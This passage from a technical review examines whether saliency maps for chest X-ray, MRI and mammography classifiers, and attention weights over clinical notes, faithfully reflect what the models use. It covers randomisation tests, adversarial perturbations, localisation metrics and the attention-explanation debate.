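| Input to the ReLU | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
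| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In uniform areas of the image, all the ReLUs are off, so the gradient is zero. Where dark changes to bright, two ReLUs turn on and the border appears in the map, even though the filter is untrained. On a chest X-ray, such borders include the ribs, the outline of the heart and the edge of a collapsed lung, so a radiologist could easily mistake an edge map for the evidence the model used.

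Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. For guided backpropagation, they cite a theoretical finding by Nie and colleagues that the method partly reconstructs the input image. That finding is also consistent with the method's nearly identical maps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph.

### Eight methods on chest films

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, brought the cascading test to radiology. They used 10,675 films from a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) dataset and 14,863 from a pneumonia dataset, both of which include expert markings of the abnormality. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, a smoothed version of integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI, which divides the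 image into regions and ranks them. There were four criteria:

- Localisation: how well the map matches the marked area.
- Sensitivity to randomised weights: whether the map changes when an Inception v3 network loses its training.
- Repeatability: the SSIM between maps from two separately trained Inception v3 networks.
- Reproducibility: the SSIM between maps from Inception v3 and DenseNet-121.

In the randomisation test, a method passed if its maps from the trained and the fully random network were less alike than 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network. Erasing the training thus had to change the map at least as much as switching to a different film. The table gives the average SSIM after randomisation, with the threshold in brackets:

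| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.250 (0.239), fail | 0.173 (0.200), pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (0.314), fail | 0.253 (0.315), pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 (0.239), fail | 0.230 (0.212), fail |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.567 (0.501), fail | 0.324 (0.600), pass |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (0.435), pass | 0.369 (0.542), pass |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 (0.359), pass | 0.234 (0.299), pass |
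| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 (0.627), pass | 0.494 (0.564), pass |
| XRAI | 0.814 (0.631), fail | 0.723 (0.646), fail |

Guided backpropagation passed on both datasets and plain gradients failed on one, the reverse of what Adebayo and colleagues found. But on the pneumothorax films, guided backpropagation passed by 0.004, Grad-CAM passed by 0.005 and plain gradients failed by 0.011, and the standard deviations were much larger, from 0.046 to 0.106. These three results could easily have been reversed. Guided backpropagation also stayed above its threshold until the last layers were randomized.

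XRAI failed clearly on both datasets, yet it was the best saliency method at localisation. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a map covers the marked area and little else, was 0.224 for pneumothorax and 0.519 for pneumonia. Arun and colleagues also averaged all the expert markings from the training and validation films into a single mask, which they used for every film. It scored 0.142 and 0.465, and no saliency method except XRAI did significantly better. Networks trained to find the abnormality scored 0.404 and 0.596.

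On the pneumonia X-rays, SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients located the disease better with a random network than with a trained one. Agreement with a radiologist's box therefore does not show that a map reflects anything the network learned.

XRAI also had the highest repeatability, at 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia, while SmoothGrad had the lowest, at 0.176 and 0.270. Reproducibility ranged from 0.169 to 0.487 for pneumothorax and from 0.184 to 0.754 for pneumonia, with XRAI again highest. Arun and colleagues set the lower benchmark at 0.5, the midpoint of the SSIM scale. For the higher benchmark, they compared two separately trained localisation networks, whose outputs had an SSIM of 0.976 for pneumothorax and 0.802 for pneumonia.

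None of the eight methods met all four criteria. No method met more than two on the pneumothorax films, even when judged against the fixed mask and the 0.5 threshold. XRAI, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM each met three on the pneumonia films.

Only the randomisation test directly checks whether a map depends on the trained weights. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations of two separately trained networks need not match. XRAI's combination of high repeatability and low sensitivity to the weights is more worrying than such a mismatch. Both results may occur because XRAI's regions follow structures in the X-ray, which are the same whatever the network has learned.

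### What a failed test can mean

A trained network and a random one may also produce matching maps even if the saliency method works well. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a typical test image shows a single object, often in the centre. A random network already responds to that object, and a trained network should respond to it too.

They therefore built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from a particular group, here the espresso. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation each marked both photographs when the network's weights were random, but only the espresso once the network was trained on the task. In another, which placed handwritten digits beside simple shapes, both methods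 marked whichever of the two the network had learned to identify. Guided backpropagation thus passed a test of the kind it had failed before. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes that a failure applies to a particular combination of method, network and task, and doesn't prove that the method ignores the weights in general.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that guided backpropagation did badly when they randomised the network, but clearly beat plain gradients, input times gradient and integrated gradients in an occlusion test. Their paper, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, gives two reasons why the randomisation test may be at fault.

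One is that SSIM rewards noise. For two maps A and B, it contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A program that ignored both the image and the network and drew random dots would get nearly the best possible score. Noisy methods such as plain gradients benefit from this too.

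Arun and colleagues partly correct for this by using a separate threshold for each method. Maps of random dots would differ as much between two patients as between two networks, so their scores would be close to the threshold and they would pass or fail by chance. Plain gradients did score close to their threshold on both datasets.

The other reason is that some layers are still intact partway through a cascading test. If the early layers don't respond to a pixel, no later layer can use it, whether trained or random, so a faithful map should leave that pixel dark in both cases. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of the VGG-16 network, areas such as a lake surface and grass stayed dark on the map. In ResNets, shortcut connections also carry signals around each layer. Randomising one late layer of a ResNet-34 left its class scores strongly correlated with the originals,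 so a faithful map should have changed little. This objection doesn't affect the verdicts in the table above, because Arun and colleagues judged the maps only after randomising the whole network.

Neither group of critics disputes the principle behind the tests. A method whose maps stayed the same for every task, whatever the network had learned, could not be faithful. Sensitivity to the weights is therefore necessary, but one failure on one dataset is weak evidence against a method, and a pass is even weaker evidence for it, since random dots can pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed when the transformer was randomised layer by layer, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The change doesn't show this, because a map can respond to the weights and still mark the wrong regions. The same limitation applies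 to Chapagai and colleagues' three-hospital study, whose maps also passed a randomisation test.

### Changing the prediction but not the map

Hospitals don't run random networks, so Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, kept the network fixed and altered the films. They trained a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert to detect five findings, and tested seven saliency methods. Their measure, prediction-saliency correlation, shows whether the map changes most on the films where the prediction changes most:

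PSC = correlation, over all test films i, between JS(p_i, p_i′) and JS(m_i, m_i′)

Here p_i and m_i are the prediction and the map for the original film, and p_i′ and m_i′ are those for the altered film. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and increases as they become less alike. PSC ranges from −1 to 1, and Zhang and colleagues regard values above 0.5 as high.

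The sensitivity test used tiny pixel changes chosen to reverse the prediction while leaving the map as it was. In one film, the probability of atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) fell from 67.1% to 2%, while the maps kept an SSIM above 0.76. Across the test films, the networks' AUC dropped from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05. The highest PSC was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.38.

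To test robustness, they instead kept the prediction the same and pulled the map towards a square in the top right corner. The AUC stayed at 0.88. The SSIM between the new map and the target square was 0.65 for Grad-CAM and 0.74 to 0.94 for the other methods. The highest PSC was 0.12, with an interval of 0 to 0.25. The paper's tables contain slightly higher values, up to 0.26 for sensitivity and 0.13 for robustness. Zhang and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a ResNet-50 on a dataset of 7,022 brain MRI images.

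They also tested a commercial prototype without access to its weights. They altered films using three networks of their own and ran them through the product. Its AUC fell by 8.6% on average across four findings, while the SSIM of its maps stayed above 0.88. The drop was much smaller than in their own networks, but it shows that an attacker would not need the vendor's code.

Two physicians then tried to pick the altered film in each of 270 pairs, after practising on 150 labelled pairs. The one with two years' experience in thoracic imaging was right 63 times, and the one with 15 years' experience was right 121 times. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the changes are hard to spot and suggest that experience may help. But guessing would give about 135 correct answers, so the more experienced physician did no better than chance. A score of 63 is far too low for guessing, so unless the physicians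 could leave pairs unanswered, the less experienced one probably saw a difference and usually mistook the altered film for the original.

Zhang and colleagues searched for alterations that would separate the map from the prediction, so the low correlations don't describe ordinary films. A map can also be faithful even if it stays the same when the prediction changes. Suppose a classifier is a weighted sum of 102,400 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.004, about one grey level in 256, can lower the class score by 4.1, enough to take it from 2 to −2.1 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.11. The gradient map stays the same and is still correct, because the weights haven't changed.

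The way Grad-CAM maps are displayed may hide part of the change. These two networks normally use average pooling, so the sum of the full map falls with the class score, but the usual rescaling removes that information. A radiologist would still see nearly the same picture at 67% and at 2%, and could not tell from it that the prediction had reversed.

### The same probabilities with different gradients

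It is also possible to change a network's gradients without changing any of its predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show this for classifiers that turn their class scores into probabilities with a softmax. With two classes, the probability of the first is

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)))

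The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same function g(x) to both scores doesn't change them. But it adds the gradient of g to the gradient of z₁, and g can be any differentiable function.

Take a film with just two pixels, a in the lung and c in the corner, and let the scores be z₁ = 2a for pneumonia and z₂ = 0 for no pneumonia. Now add 5c to both:

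| | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| Score for pneumonia | 2a | 2a + 5c |
| Score for no pneumonia | 0 | 5c |
| Probability of pneumonia at a = 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of the pneumonia score (lung, corner) | 2, 0 | 2, 5 |
| Gradient of the probability at a = 1 (lung, corner) | 0.21, 0 | 0.21, 0 |

The two networks give the same probability for every film, but a gradient map of the pneumonia score is brightest in the lung for one and in the corner for the other. Training doesn't prevent this, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), researchers altered a VGG19 network in this way. Grad-CAM maps computed from the altered network's scores consistently highlighted the upper left corner of photographs, while maps computed after the softmax were the same as before the alteration.

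Ordinary networks don't usually have such absurd gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because training incidentally makes the scores capture what images of each class typically look like. In their experiments on small photographs, strengthening this property made the gradient maps clearer. If they are right, a clear map may partly show what pneumonia films generally look like rather than what the network uses to tell them from healthy ones.

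One recommendation is that perturbation tests track the probability or the accuracy instead of the class score. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the class score for their maps because the probability also depends on the scores of competing classes. A map of the difference between two class scores, z₁ − z₂, includes the competing class explicitly and cancels any term added equally to both scores.

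The argument doesn't apply directly to most chest film classifiers, which use a separate sigmoid to convert each finding's score to a probability. Each probability depends only on its own score, so an added term changes the prediction. With c = 0.5, adding 5c would raise a pneumonia score from 2 to 4.5 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.99. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the score multiplied by p(1 − p), which is the same for every pixel, so maps of the two gradients look identical once the software has scaled the colours.

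## If a map marks the lesion, did the model use the lesion?

Radiologists' outlines are the most widely available standard for judging saliency maps of medical images. The localisation score, which measures how well a map matches the outline, depends heavily on the metric used and the size of the lesion.

### Three measures of overlap

The pointing game gives a hit rate, the percentage of images on which the map's brightest pixel lies inside the expert's region. Intersection over union (IoU) needs a threshold first, to turn the map into a marked area, and then compares the two areas:

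IoU = (area inside both regions) / (area inside at least one of them)

The third measure is the share of total saliency that falls inside the expert's region. It appears in papers as relevance mass accuracy, precision-mass or attribution mass in mask.

Take an image of 100 × 100 pixels with a lesion of 20 × 20, which is 4% of the area. Suppose each map spreads its saliency evenly over the area it marks, with the brightest pixel at a random point in that area:

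| The map marks | Chance of a hit | IoU | Share inside the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| a 10 × 10 square inside the lesion | 100% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| a 40 × 40 square around the lesion | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a 20 × 20 square, half of it beside the lesion | 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| the whole image | 4% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A map can have a high hit rate and share if it is concentrated somewhere in the lesion, even if it misses most of it. IoU is lower when the marked area is too small or too large. If the area is ρ times the size of the lesion, IoU can't exceed 1/ρ. This limits Grad-CAM's score on small lesions, because its cells cover 32 × 32 pixels in a typical chest film classifier. One cell has about ten times the area of a nodule 10 pixels wide, so its IoU with the nodule is at most 0.10.

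The last row of the table gives the chance level, which is the fraction of the image that the lesion covers. A hit rate of 10% is ten times chance for a nodule that covers 1% of the film, but half of chance for an enlarged heart that covers 20%. The heart is also in nearly the same place on every frontal film, so a map that always marked the lower centre would hit it regardless of the image.

### Seven methods against radiologists

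CheXlocalize, published by a Stanford team in 2022, was then the reference benchmark for chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on CheXpert's 668 test X-rays. Three others independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, which gave the team a human score to compare with the maps' scores.

The team tested Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, Eigen-CAM, occlusion, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which both pass contributions backwards through the layers. They ran the first three on DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4, and the others on DenseNet-121 only. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally localised best, but its IoU was 24.0% below the radiologists' on average, and its hit rate was 29.4% below.

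The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists varied widely between findings. It was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% on IoU and 65.9% on hit rate. Grad-CAM did significantly worse than the radiologists on five of the ten findings by IoU and on seven by hit rate. It had a higher IoU than they did for atelectasis and consolidation, and more than double theirs for consolidation. The radiologists' outlines often overlapped poorly with the reference outlines, and their best average IoU was 0.720, for an enlarged heart. IoU is therefore a strict measure for findings with vague borders, and the team recommended using hit rate alongside it.

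The maps could localise a finding poorly even when the network classified it accurately. The network detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUC of 0.969, but the maps had an IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 35.5%. Maps were worse for findings that were small, elongated or had irregular outlines. The effect of size is hard to interpret because maps score higher on larger regions by chance, and Grad-CAM's coarse grid affects those regions less.

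The team also reported that maps were better when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 between probability and IoU over all findings. Part of this correlation comes from the calculation itself, because the team blanked every map whose probability fell below a chosen threshold, which set its IoU to zero. When they used hit rates on correctly detected findings instead, confidence correlated with localisation for only four of the ten findings. These results weakly support their suggestion that saliency maps may be safer to use when the network makes a confident positive prediction.

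The team acknowledged that these scores cannot show whether the network or the saliency method was responsible for a poor match.

### Moving the box

None of these comparisons tested how well a map would score if it reflected only where findings usually occur. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, turned each map into a box and compared it with boxes of the same size that were shifted, placed at random, or centred on the film. The test used 984 boxes drawn by radiologists from ChestX-ray14 and counted a box as correct if its IoU reached 0.1, which is a lenient threshold.

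On DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM's boxes were correct for 53% of cases, averaged over eight findings, compared with 36% for the best of the moved boxes. The class activation map scored 48%, compared with 37%. A box of the right size in a plausible place could therefore achieve most of each score. On a related measure, which divides the overlap by the area of the predicted box alone, a moved box was correct in every case of enlarged heart. Across three networks and both measures, Grad-CAM and the class activation map reliably beat the moved boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings.

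Radiologists can pass this test. When Qiu applied it to the CheXlocalize radiologists, their boxes beat the moved boxes on four to seven of the seven or eight findings that a moved box did not already solve. Grad-CAM beat the moved boxes on two or three findings in CheXlocalize, and its average score across findings on the related measure was slightly below that of the best moved boxes.

The results also show that a localisation score depends on the threshold. For a DenseNet with average pooling, Grad-CAM is the positive part of the class activation map, so the two should mark the same places. Yet over all 984 boxes, Grad-CAM scored 0.569 and the class activation map 0.527, probably because the program kept every pixel above the midpoint of the map's range. If a class activation map runs from −10 to 10, its midpoint is 0. Grad-CAM sets the negative values to zero, which raises the midpoint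 to 5 and shrinks the marked area. The class activation boxes were typically 5.9 times as large as the radiologists' and the Grad-CAM boxes 2.8 times. When the thresholds were adjusted to bring both to about 1.4 times, the scores were closer, at 0.586 and 0.578.

### Overlap on wrong diagnoses

A map can mark a real abnormality even when the classifier mislabels it. *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,528 integrated gradients maps of X-rays from VinDr-CXR. The study used two convolutional networks and a transformer, and kept only boxes on which at least two of three radiologists agreed.

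When the prediction was correct, the share of saliency inside the box was at most 0.153 for any of the networks. That would be nearly twice the chance level if the boxes covered 8% of the film, but only about the chance level if they covered 15%.

The false positives are more informative because Zain and colleagues compared their saliency with a calculated chance level. When a network named the wrong finding on an abnormal film, its saliency on the real abnormality averaged 9.8% above chance. A radiologist who saw such a map highlighting diseased tissue might think the diagnosis was correct.

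Maps could look equally convincing when the model missed the finding. In 51.4% of the findings that the transformer missed, the map still highlighted the annotated region, including every enlarged heart it missed. The heart occupies a large central area, so some of the overlap for this finding may be due to chance. The study also excluded collapsed lung, consolidation and atelectasis because of how it chose which class to explain, so the percentages don't describe chest X-rays in general.

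### Maps of volumes

In a volume, a map has to find the right slice as well as the right place within it. Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025), in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, compared two networks on breast MRI, chest CT and knee MRI. One was a three-dimensional ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM. The other encoded each slice with the DINOv2 transformer, combined the slices with a second transformer, and used the attention weights of both as its map. A radiologist with five years' experience rated 50 maps per network for each type of scan, without being told which network had produced them:

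| Scan | ResNet: AUC | Right slice | Core of the lesion | Transformer: AUC | Right slice | Core of the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 0.91 | 23 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.94 | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Chest CT | 0.92 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.95 | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | 0.69 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.85 | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

None of the ResNet's 150 maps pointed to the core of the lesion, although it classified breast MRI and chest CT almost as well as the transformer. A network probably couldn't reach an AUC of 0.92 for malignant lung nodules without using the nodule or the tissue around it, so the maps probably missed the lesions at least partly because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse. But the study changed the network and the saliency method at the same time, and nobody ran a perturbation test. Müller-Franzes and colleagues describe the transformer's maps as better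 explanations, but their ratings show only that a single reader judged these maps better at finding lesions.

### Better localisation without better faithfulness

A map can localise well without containing any information about the classifier. Qiu built one by measuring how unusual each patch of a film looked compared with the same position in 1,000 other films. The program used no diagnoses, and its map is the same whichever classifier is being explained. By the IoU criterion, this map was correct in 50% of cases, compared with 48% for the class activation map and 53% for Grad-CAM. Multiplying it by the class activation map raised the score to 60%. Of the three maps that Qiu checked against occlusion, this combined map localised best and was the least faithful to the classifier.

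Developers can also train a network to produce maps that localise better. Akter and colleagues did this by adding a term, called contrastive Grad-CAM consistency, to the usual training loss. The program flips or crops a scan, computes Grad-CAM for the altered version, and applies the same flip or crop to the original scan's map. The added term rewards the network when these two maps resemble each other more than they resemble the maps of other scans in the batch. The training uses no tumour outlines, so any gain in localisation is a by-product.

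The data were 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients with one of three types of tumour. Akter and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with and without the added term and tested both on patients the networks had not seen:

| Measure | Usual training | With consistency term | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% | higher |
| Hit rate | 27.2% | 36.0% | higher |
| Share of saliency in the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | higher |
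| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| Region removal | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

Region removal works like deletion, except that it removes whole superpixels, 70 per image, and its score rises as the output falls. Localisation clearly improved. Insertion also improved, but deletion got worse and region removal stayed the same. The individual tumour types followed no common pattern either. For meningioma, deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41, while insertion worsened from 0.96 to 0.90.

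These results don't show that faithfulness stayed the same, because the changes in insertion and deletion are smaller than the typical variation between the five test groups, and all the training used one random seed. The two columns also describe different networks, and Edin and colleagues showed that perfect explanations of different networks can get different scores. Akter and colleagues draw the narrower conclusion that a gain in localisation is no evidence of a gain in faithfulness, and this holds regardless. Another reason for caution is that tumour type can be predicted from parts of these slices outside the tumour.

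A more direct approach compares the maps with expert boxes during training. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) fine-tuned DenseNet-121 on VinDr-CXR for seven findings, using a loss that makes this comparison. They report that the loss can substantially improve what they call spatial faithfulness. However, both of their measures compare the map with the radiologists' boxes, so they measure localisation.

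Such training could succeed without making the network use the lesion. Each cell of a Grad-CAM map draws on a wide area of the film, so a network could learn to carry information from a metal token, or from the texture of healthy lung, into the cells over the lesion. The map would move to the lesion and the loss would fall, but the prediction would still depend on the token or the healthy lung. Nobody has shown that this happened in either study, but a localisation score could not detect it.

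Supervising maps may sometimes improve both localization and faithfulness. *CAMAL* (2026) trained a model's attention to match segmentation masks and compared it with earlier attention supervision. The area under the removal curve was 39% lower and the area under the insertion curve was 35.3% higher, which both suggest greater faithfulness. This comparison is also between different trained models, so part of the difference may come from the models rather than the maps.

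Fine-tuning can also make a model's maps more plausible but less faithful. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested MedGemma, a medical model that gives text answers to questions about images. Fine-tuning all its layers raised the attention map's hit rate on CheXlocalize from 7.2% to 42.9%, above the 37.5% of Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 trained on chest films. On PadChest, another set of chest films, they covered each of 256 patches in turn and recorded how much the answer's margin dropped. The rank correlation between attention and these drops was −0.098 before fine-tuning and −0.168 after it, so patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less to the answer. The localisation and occlusion results come from different films, so they don't prove that the same maps were both plausible and unfaithful.

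### Dense breasts

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* measures localisation, faithfulness and the classifier's reliance on the lesion separately. Dense breast tissue appears white on a mammogram, as many tumours do, so it can hide them. The audit examines whether saliency maps are also worse at locating cancers in dense breasts, and whether the cause is the image, the classifier or the map.

It covers 1,345 views of breasts with cancer, 632 of them dense. Three kinds of convolutional network were trained to tell malignant from benign lesions, and Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion supplied the maps. The pointing game counted a hit if the peak fell within 5 mm of the lesion. For the share of saliency, the audit used a score that corrects for the size of the lesion, the energy lift:

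λ = log₂ { [E / |M|] / [(1 − E) / |R|] }

E is the lesion's share of the saliency, |M| is the lesion's area and |R| is the area of the rest of the breast. The energy lift is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of saliency per pixel inside the lesion to saliency per pixel outside it. An even map scores 0 whatever the lesion's size, and each doubling of the ratio adds 1 bit. The median lesion covers 1.3% of the breast. If it receives 5% of the saliency, the ratio is (0.05/0.013) / (0.95/0.987), or about 4, and the energy lift is 2 bits. Before scoring, the audit mixes 1% of an even map into each map so that the score stays finite when the lesion receives no saliency.

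Measuring a model's reliance on the lesion doesn't require a saliency map. The program rescales the class score to calibrate it, then records how far the score drops when the lesion is filled in from the surrounding tissue. It also fills in up to five areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast and subtracts their average drop from the lesion's. If filling in the lesion lowers the score by 0.5 and filling in the other areas lowers it by an average of 0.2, the result is 0.3. A result of 0 means the lesion mattered no more to the score than the other areas did on average.

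The table shows the dense-breast average minus the average for other breasts, so negative numbers mean worse localisation or less reliance in dense breasts:

| Measure | Unadjusted gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Energy lift, Grad-CAM (bits) | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Energy lift, integrated gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Energy lift, occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 |
| Hits per 100 cancers, Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 |
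| Hits per 100 cancers, integrated gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 |
| Hits per 100 cancers, occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 |
| Reliance on the lesion (class score) | −0.34 | −0.24 |

Grad-CAM's peak hit 44% of cancers in dense breasts and 58% in non-dense breasts. Different chance hit rates can't explain this gap, because a random peak would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts. The unadjusted gap reflects the maps that patients with dense breasts would actually receive.

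The adjusted gaps compare similar lesions in similar breasts. In dense breasts, 58.7% of the malignant views showed calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), compared with 31.8% in other breasts. Calcifications scored 1.81 bits lower than solid masses, which accounts for most of the change in energy lift. After adjustment, only occlusion kept a statistically significant energy-lift gap, and most of it came from one of the three networks. When the adjustment could differ between saliency methods, all three gaps were about −0.2 bits and none was significant. The remaining gaps in hit rate were also not significant after correction for the number of tests.

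Whether to adjust for lesion type is debatable. Dense tissue may hide masses, so that doctors find cancers there mostly through calcifications. Lesion type would then be partly a consequence of density, and adjusting for it would remove some of density's real effect. In a model that adjusted only for breast size, view and a marker of the scanner or site, Grad-CAM had a gap of −0.51 bits.

Two controls help locate the cause of the density gap. The first is a map made without a classifier, by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a lightly blurred one, which leaves small spots that stand out from their surroundings. This map scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so the lesions there were less conspicuous. All three saliency methods had larger unadjusted gaps, but only occlusion's excess over this map's gap remained significant after correction. The second control replaced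 the networks' learned weights with random ones. The gap then disappeared for both methods tested, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, so part of it depends on what the networks learned.

In the reliance test, the networks used the lesion less in dense breasts, before and after adjustment, although the adjusted result was exploratory and its confidence interval ran from −0.46 to −0.02. The maps passed a basic test of faithfulness. With ROAD's fill, removing the most salient pixels lowered the score more than removing the least salient ones in 94% to 99% of views, and the adjusted results did not differ significantly with density. If the maps are roughly faithful and the networks rely less on the lesion in dense breasts, the maps should mark the lesion less there. A hospital that judged the maps by localisation alone might replace the saliency method when the problem was the classifier.

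The audit used digitised film and included only lesions that a radiologist had found, so it left out cancers completely hidden by dense tissue. The networks also classified less accurately in dense breasts, with an AUC of 0.755 against 0.820.

### Intervening on the region

Overlap supports the claim that the map marks the lesion more often, or more strongly, than an uninformative map would. Even this claim requires a comparison with chance, and preferably with a control such as Qiu's moved boxes. Testing whether the classifier relied on the lesion requires changing the lesion and observing the output.

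The result of such a test can vary between datasets for the same model. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested CheXagent, a model specialised in chest films, by covering either the radiologist's box or a random area of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, covering the box reduced the margin of the answer by 0.568 more than covering the random area. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, with a confidence interval that included zero. Blurring the box on VinDr-CXR instead of painting it grey gave a larger effect, 0.692, so the grey paint alone is unlikely to explain the result.

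If covering the lesion has only a small effect on the model's output, the model may still have used the lesion, because the same evidence may appear elsewhere on the film, as when there is fluid on both sides of the chest. The test has to cover every area that could support the same diagnosis, either as one region or in combinations.

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. It takes films on which experts have marked a finding, edits the marked region, and keeps only the cases where the edit shows that the region drives the model's answer. In those cases, a map that fails to highlight the region has missed something the model used, so poor overlap counts against the map. The selection excludes predictions that rest entirely on a shortcut, so a good score on the remaining cases can't show whether a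 method would reveal a shortcut.

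## Do highlighted words in clinical notes show what a text classifier uses?

Highlighting in clinical notes often comes from attention weights, because many models that assign billing codes already compute them. In 2019, researchers disagreed over whether these weights explain a prediction, and both sides ran tests on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. They used LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word while updating a running summary. Transformers have since largely replaced LSTMs, but the argument applies to them too.

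### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained LSTMs with an attention layer on top. One predicted whether a discharge summary had the code for diabetes, and another whether a patient's anaemia was chronic or acute. If attention explains the output, its ranking of the words should be similar to rankings based on gradients or on how much the output changes when each word is left out. They measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the two clinical tasks, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.38 to 0.47, and the values for leaving out words were similar. A τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

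A simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer reached 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. The problem is therefore probably that the LSTM mixes information from different words. Its vector for each word also contains information from the surrounding words, so a high weight on that vector need not refer to the word itself.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights without changing the rest of the network. In one test, they shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In another, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the learned ones while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. In both tests, the prediction often stayed nearly the same. To see how this can happen, suppose three positions in a note carry evidence of 3, 1 and 2 for a diagnosis. Weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give a score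 of 2, and so do weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which highlight the first two positions instead of the third.

The evidence for attention was stronger on the diabetes task. When the network predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only weights fairly close to the learned ones. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words almost always indicate diabetes, so the score drops sharply if the weights move away from them. When the network predicted no diabetes, very different weights gave the same output. This is weaker evidence against attention than it seems, because if no word points to diabetes, nearly any weights will give the same low score.

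Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the tests on five more clinical tasks, including predicting readmission, death within a year and complications after hip or knee surgery. For the LSTMs, τ ranged from 0.24 to 0.49, and changing the weights again left most predictions unchanged. They also replaced the learned weights with ones from a logistic regression, which gives each word the same importance wherever it appears. The AUC changed by at most 0.05, although the two sets of weights could differ considerably. But LSTMs trained without attention had an AUC 0.08 to 0.13 lower, so these networks needed some way to pick out relevant words, though not necessarily the one they had learned.

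Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. A trained network computes its weights from the note, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new ones separately for every note, without showing that a single network could produce them all. It is also unsurprising that different weights give the same answer when there are about 2,000 of them and only one output number. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention may be *an* explanation even if it is not the only one.

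They therefore trained a complete network to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. Such networks existed, but their weights differed less from the original ones than those Jain and Wallace had found. To see whether the new weights were as meaningful, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simple model that looks at each word without its context. The table shows its F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

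| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia |
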